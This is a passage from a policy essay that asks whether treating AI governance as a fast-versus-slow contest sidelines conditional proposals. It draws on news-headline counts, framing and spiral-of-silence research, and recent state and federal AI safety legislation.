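- Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, gave its length or its new date.
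- Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, chose the pause in releases.
- The Straits Times chose the limit on AI improving itself.

The remaining headline, Kanchwala's, used the word "pacing" without indicating whether that meant going slower.

| Subject of the headline | September | November 30 | Total |
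|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing AI in general | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| A particular delay, pause or limit | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Pacing, with no direction given | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A condition for slowing, stopping or resuming | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone else might sort a few of these differently. Constantin's "speed limit", for example, could mean a limit on all AI development, which would make the first total four. No headline contained a condition, and the subheadings and opening sentences add only one: Johnson's subheading quoted Amodei's warning that he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". But at least five of the eight November stories gave a safety or security reason near the top, and a reader can often guess the condition from the reason.

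Readers who continued past the opening could also find the conditions. The Straits Times reported what would extend the training delay and compared the 14 days with the 60 to 90 days. Lotz's story described Amodei's September essay as a call for a slowdown, and only near the end did it summarize the five principles and quote his rejection of a pause.

The sample is small and wasn't chosen at random, so it can't show how the press as a whole covered the proposal. Three stories from September are too few to establish that coverage became more specific. If it did, the most likely reason is that Amodei had more specific news to offer. The count also has no comparison group. Headlines about tax bills probably leave out conditions too, so the omission here may have nothing to do with the argument over AI speed. Finally, the count doesn't measure what readers believed after reading the stories.

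### Was the proposal flattened, or was it a slowdown?

The replies from Washington are the best evidence that the speed framing reduced Amodei's proposal to a question of fast or slow. Trump spoke about who would win the race, which has little bearing on whether outside evaluators should work inside Anthropic. Sacks and Johnson answered a request to go slower but mostly didn't address the request for common rules. Basu wrote that politicians were divided over whether to unleash AI or contain it, but also that their policy ideas didn't match what the labs were asking for. If people are sorted only by whether they want AI to go faster or slower, Amodei is on the same side as Sanders and Casar, even though he opposes the pause they want.

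It was accurate to call Amodei's proposal a slowdown. He wrote in bold that the industry must slow the pace, repeated it on CBS, and used the words "slow down" again in November. But that description left out how large the slowdown would be, which activities it would affect, and what would end it. Amodei gave less detail about some of these in September than he did later.

The second reading explains the headlines better, and the first explains how some of the politicians responded. Neither shows that the framing hurt the proposal. Basu mentions a narrower bill from Republican Senator John Thune and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar that would require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. The bill wouldn't have required anyone to slow down, yet it had already stalled when Amodei's first essay appeared.

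The three steps also fared differently. Altman promised embedded evaluators on the first day, and by the end of November AI chief executives had signed a White House accord that recommended similar steps for the whole industry. The United States and China had set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a small part of the global coordination that Amodei wanted. No law yet limited how fast any company could develop AI. Embedded evaluators, the step least related to speed, thus spread furthest, as one would expect if the framing hurt the other two. But evaluators also require the least sacrifice from a company of any of Amodei's ideas, and Karpf would add that they are the easiest to ignore without government backing.

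## Whether the two-sided framing crowds out other positions

Amodei's proposal is a single case, and it might have met the same reception without any argument about speed. Anyone who thinks the speed framing regularly hurts conditional and differential positions has to say what those positions lose. The table lists four tests, and a position can do badly on one and well on another.

| Test | Result that would suggest crowding out | Result that would count against it |
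|---|---|---|
| Share of attention | Conditional proposals get a smaller share of AI coverage when the argument over speed grows louder | Their share holds steady or rises |
| Accuracy of reporting | Reporters drop conditions from AI proposals more often than from proposals about taxes or medicines | They drop conditions about equally often |
| Willingness to voice the position | People with conditional views keep quiet more often than people at either extreme | They speak up about as often |
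| Uptake in law | Conditional rules fail more often than plain bans and plain deregulation, and opponents object to them as slowdowns | Conditional rules do at least as well, or fail for unrelated reasons |

Even attention is harder to measure than it sounds, because a proposal's share of coverage can fall while the number of articles describing it rises. Suppose newspapers publish 1,000 articles about AI policy in one month, and 100 of them (10 percent) describe a conditional proposal. The next month, during a loud argument about speed, they publish 4,000 articles, and 200 of them (5 percent) describe the proposal. A casual reader is now less likely to come across it in any one article, but a legislator's aide who reads everything will see it twice as often.

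Evidence on attention and accuracy is limited. Anthis and colleagues found that speed was the main moral debate among the people they studied, and none of the eleven headlines about Amodei's proposal contained a condition. Neither finding includes a comparison with a debate that people don't frame around speed.

### Does one worry push out another?

The best experiments on attention concern a different dispute, over whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. Critics of the AI safety camp have long said that it does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States.

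Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about existential risks, another's were about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

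The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected people's ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. A dash means there is no reported result.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
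| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven numbers are positive, the opposite of what the critics would expect, though only the first is statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. The one negative number, a drop of 0.42 in Study 2, narrowly missed significance after the same correction. The drop didn't reappear in Study 3, which had 4,800 participants compared with Study 2's 3,000. The experiments therefore show no consistent sign of distraction, but they don't rule out a small effect on how much people think present harms matter.

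This suggests that people don't have a fixed amount of concern about AI to divide up. If hearing about extinction doesn't make people forget biased software, hearing an argument about speed may not make them forget a proposal for independent testing.

But Hoes and Gilardi did not test the speed framing. Their participants did not read an exchange between an accelerationist and an advocate of a pause, and they rated dangers, not conditional policies. They also rated each danger separately, so they could raise all their ratings at once, while an editor with one front page or a Senate leader with a few days of floor time has to choose among issues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, similarly accepts the finding about individuals but considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open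 question.

A few facts also count against the distraction argument. Biden's executive order of October 2023 came a few months after the extinction statement and dealt with bias and fraud as well as catastrophic risks. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Gebru's institute, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, so its annual support grew after extinction became news. One foundation's grants are weak evidence, though, since Ford may have been committed to DAIR regardless of the news coverage. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of AI hype, has since said that he was wrong about the distraction argument.

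Cause and effect are hard to separate here. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment, and offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused the boom, which then led more people to worry about extinction. ChatGPT could also have increased coverage of both the argument over speed and the proposals that argument is said to crowd out. A researcher who only counted articles might then see the two rise together and conclude that the framing helps those proposals get coverage.

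### When people hear both sides

In 2004 the political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault pointed out that most of the early framing experiments, which made the public look easy to manipulate, gave each participant only one frame, although in real politics people usually hear the other side too. They asked Americans whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally, reminding some about free speech, warning some about violence, and doing both for others. People who heard only one frame moved toward its side, while those who heard both were more likely to answer in line with their general values.

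Dennis Chong and James Druckman extended this work in 2007 by varying how strong the frames were and how often people encountered them. Other participants judged beforehand which arguments about a plan to limit urban growth were persuasive. Strong arguments on opposite sides largely cancelled each other out. A strong argument also influenced people more than a weak one, even when they saw the weak one more than once.

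These results are probably the best reason to doubt that the speed framing does much harm to public opinion. Someone who hears an accelerationist and then an advocate of a pause may judge by the values they already held. For many people that would mean taking a conditional position, since most voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred mandatory standards both to a ban and to no regulation.

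This conclusion is limited, however, because participants could only be more or less in favor of the rally or the growth plan. Their answers could not show whether an exchange between two sides had put a third option out of mind. Both frames also appealed to values that most people share. If someone's main worry is which companies will control AI, an exchange about cures and extinction may not bring that worry to mind.

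### Keeping quiet

A person can hold a conditional view and never mention it. In 1974 the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people notice which opinions are gaining support and tend to keep quiet when they think theirs is losing it, because they fear isolation. Their silence makes the opinion look rarer than it is, which silences more people, a process she called the spiral of silence. To study it, she asked people to imagine a long train journey with a stranger who held a particular view, and to say whether they would want to talk about it.

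People are usually only slightly more willing to speak up when they think others agree with them. In 2018 Jörg Matthes and colleagues combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10 between perceived agreement and willingness to speak, which means perceived agreement accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in willingness. The effect was considerably stronger when people imagined talking to family, friends or neighbors about issues that affected them directly.

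People can also believe they are outnumbered when they aren't. Gregg Sparkman and colleagues asked more than 6,000 Americans to estimate public support for climate policies that 66 to 80 percent of the public supported. The average estimate was only 37 to 43 percent. Supporters of conditional AI rules could easily make the same mistake, because they are a majority in polls but don't run the accounts that get the most attention on X.

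Many people have voiced conditional positions, at least in public. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, had signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement by the time George Whitesides, a California Democrat, backed a bill in response to it. On September 16, 2026, a coalition asked Senate leaders for binding standards and mandatory independent audits in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The request does not mention a pause, and its signatories include both groups that work on present harms, such as Consumer Reports and Common Cause, and groups that worry about extinction, such as the Future of Life Institute.

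This is only weak evidence that people aren't staying silent. Advocates are paid to speak, and an employee who signs along with a thousand colleagues takes less risk than one who speaks first. The evidence also leaves out the people who decided not to sign, because nobody can count them.

Some people seem to adapt to the speed framing instead of falling silent. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have a bill that would require powerful AI systems to have a kill switch. In a statement from Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supports the bill, said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and argued that developers who can shut down their systems will release products sooner. That may well be true, but it is telling that a supporter of a kill switch recommended it as a way to accelerate.

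### When an extreme wing helps

The loudest people on the cautious side could harm moderates by making the whole cause look unreasonable, or help them by making them look sensible in comparison. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested these possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement, and the researchers varied how radical the other group was. The presence of a radical group increased support for the moderates, even though the description of the moderates stayed the same. Participants saw the moderates as less radical by contrast and identified with them more.

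There is some evidence of this outside of experiments. In November 2022 the British climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted traffic on the M25, the motorway around London. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed people before and after and found that those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group.

Both findings may be less encouraging for AI moderates than they look. Simpson and colleagues found that radical tactics, such as damaging property, produced the effect, while a radical agenda did not. The extreme wing of the AI safety movement is radical mostly in its agenda. It seeks a ban on superintelligence through books, petitions and bills. A few activists have gone on hunger strike or blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, but most voters have probably never heard of them.

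The contrast also requires people to notice that there are two groups. Simpson and colleagues described the moderates and the radicals separately, but a newspaper reader who has learned to call both "doomers" has no separate moderate group to prefer. The speed framing might therefore harm moderates by obscuring a comparison that would otherwise help them.

### What three states passed

Legislators can respond to an extreme proposal differently from the public, since they have to either pass a bill or pass nothing. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill by state senator Scott Wiener. Newsom objected that it regulated models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He therefore rejected a bill that set conditions on building AI by arguing that regulation should distinguish between its uses.

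Wiener returned with a milder bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it a year later. This resembles what happened with California's milder nuclear bills in 1976, although the stronger bill's failure wasn't the only change, since Newsom had also commissioned an expert report in between. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes Wiener as wanting more transparency and accountability, but also wanting to "accelerate" AI development and make it more democratic. The law accordingly set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

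AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of a law that covers AI models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The law's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each of these companies must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, and what it will do if the model has them. A catastrophe here is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The company must also follow its framework, so if-then commitments that were once voluntary now have some legal force.

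The state doesn't choose the thresholds, though, and a company can change its own. It must publish any significant change within 30 days, with a justification. A company could therefore drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, as long as it explained why.

New York briefly went further with the original RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. It prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that Hochul had agreed to sign only if lawmakers amended the act. The March 2026 amendments removed the prohibition, dropped annual independent audits, and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and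 $3 million for later ones.

Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three states therefore require companies to describe their conditions, but none sets its own condition for stopping a model.

Supporters of these laws had reasons for starting with transparency that have nothing to do with factions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence when governments don't yet know enough to write good rules. Governments that act early may lock in bad policy, but people may get hurt if they wait. Requiring companies to disclose their tests and report incidents could help a later legislature choose sensible thresholds. AEI, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, agrees that transparency is the right place to start when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

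### What stalled in Congress

By mid-September 2026, Congress had not agreed on any of its many AI bills. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. In the Senate, John Kennedy's kill switch bill, Josh Hawley's safety bill and Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence also had no timetable for a vote, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

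The proposals at both extremes failed along with the conditional ones, whereas crowding out implies that the conditional ones do worse. The ban failed, and the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium on state AI laws, the clearest legislative victory accelerationists had sought. Only a few percent of the bills introduced in a typical Congress become law, whatever their subject.

The reasons politicians gave also fit the speed framing only in part. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes several. Mike Johnson, who had already rejected a moratorium, now said it would make America lose its edge over China. That answered Sanders, but not the sponsors of most other bills, who hadn't asked for a moratorium. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, which is an argument about authority. John Barrasso, the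 second-ranking Senate Republican, cited a crowded schedule, and Ted Cruz wondered whether the parties could agree. Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed a weak federal standard that would override state laws. Only Johnson clearly treated the issue as a choice between going ahead and stopping, although politicians don't always tell reporters their real reasons.

The most developed bill at that point was the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that they turned the core of a discussion draft into a bill in only seven weeks. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require developers to publish frameworks and hire auditors if, over three years, they had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Developers with more than $5 billion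 in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need an assessment from a licensed outside organization.

The assessors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. That standard favors neither fast nor slow development, so it is a good example of a conditional position in legal language. Oddly, though, the coverage rules would exempt a laboratory that had spent $12 billion but sold almost nothing from both the framework and the outside assessment, however dangerous its model was.

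Three stronger proposals were before Congress by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. The table compares them with the state laws.

| Law or bill | Status on December 4, 2026 | What could stop a model |
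|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Only the company's own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, original version | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | An unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| New York's RAISE Act, amended version | Takes effect January 2027 | Only the company's own framework |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Before Congress | A government order against a dangerous model |
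| MONITOR Act | Before Congress | Lack of approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Failure to meet government standards, or an order from the Commerce Secretary |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a differential rule. It would let CAISI, a federal testing center, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep humans involved in AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Companies could still use the same models to look for medicines.

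These proposals are too new to count as failures, and they show how quickly a conditional idea can now reach a legislature. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), published on September 13, Schiff praised the suggestion of independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted a law to require them. His bill was ready by December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The autumn's argument over speed seems to have brought these ideas more attention from legislators.

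The executive branch moved faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. New York had dropped its own audit requirement nine months earlier.

### Other reasons why conditions fail

Companies have a financial interest in weak rules, however people frame the debate. If that interest explains which provisions became law, lawmakers should have dropped the expensive ones and kept the rest. New York's amendments mostly fit this pattern. Lawmakers removed the ban on risky releases and the annual audits but kept the duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fear of slowing AI doesn't explain dropping the audits very well, because an audit doesn't slow a company down much. But neither money nor fear of slowing AI explains very well why lawmakers also removed the act's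 whistleblower protections, which cost companies little and which California's law includes.

Accelerationists rely so heavily on competition with China that it is difficult to separate from the speed framing. But politicians who really fear China should object only to rules that slow American companies down. The FRONTIER Act would mainly require published frameworks and outside checks, which needn't delay a model by much. Yet in mid-September Roll Call reported that no AI safety bill, including that one, seemed to have enough support to advance.

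Disagreement over state laws may explain more. LawAI, a legal research group, writes that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state laws before Trahan agreed. Some Democrats and safety advocates disliked the July version of the FRONTIER Act because it would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined it, though the two are still talking. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act also promise to let states go further. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, Maloy, the bill's only Republican sponsor, emphasized leaving room for Utah's own safeguards.

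Conditional rules are also complicated and slow to set up, because someone has to define the dangerous capability, choose a test and license the testers. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, and by then companies would probably have released several more generations of models, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. A one-sentence ban is easier to write, but it hasn't passed either, so complexity can't be the whole explanation.

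Finally, people may not fight hard for a conditional law that nobody can enforce. California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation. The smallest developers covered by the law's main duties have $500 million in annual revenue, so they take in that much in about 18 hours. The groups that wrote to the Senate in September complained that transparency without binding standards would keep falling short. If supporters don't campaign for a bill because it is weak, an observer could wrongly conclude that the two-sided framing crowded them out.

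### An experiment that could settle more of it

Researchers could test the speed framing directly by showing all participants the same proposal but varying what they read before it. Half would read an article that presents AI policy as a contest between people who want to speed up and people who want to slow down. The others would read an equally long article about four or five positions, including some about particular technologies.

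Everyone would then read a proposal from the same invented senator. Half of each group would read that companies must stop training a model if outside testers find that it could escape its developers' control, and may resume once the testers confirm a fix. The rest would read about a plain two-year pause. The researchers would measure support by asking whether participants backed the proposal, accuracy by asking what would allow training to resume, and willingness to speak by offering to send a comment to each participant's representative under the participant's name.

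The plain pause is included as a comparison because the contest article might make people dislike every restriction on AI. If the article cut support for the conditional proposal from 60 to 50 percent and support for the pause from 40 to 36, the conditional proposal would have lost 6 points more, and that extra loss would be evidence of crowding out. If both had lost 10 points, the article would have reduced support for restrictions in general.

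Such an experiment would need about 3,100 people in each of the four groups, or roughly 12,500 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an extra loss of 5 points with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Hoes and Gilardi recruited almost that many people.

A survey still can't show what happens in newsrooms. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White (2017) persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish stories on chosen subjects in randomly selected weeks, and measured how much more people then discussed those subjects on social media. Editors could publish the two kinds of article about AI in the same way, and researchers could compare how often people mentioned a condition in the following days with how often they did so in ordinary weeks.

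Evidence about how framing affects which positions become law will mostly have to come from comparing bills, because researchers can't randomly assign framings to Congress. So far there are only three state laws and a handful of federal proposals to compare. Researchers could send state legislators the same bill summary with different introductions and see who asks for the full text, but asking for a bill's text is very different from voting for it.
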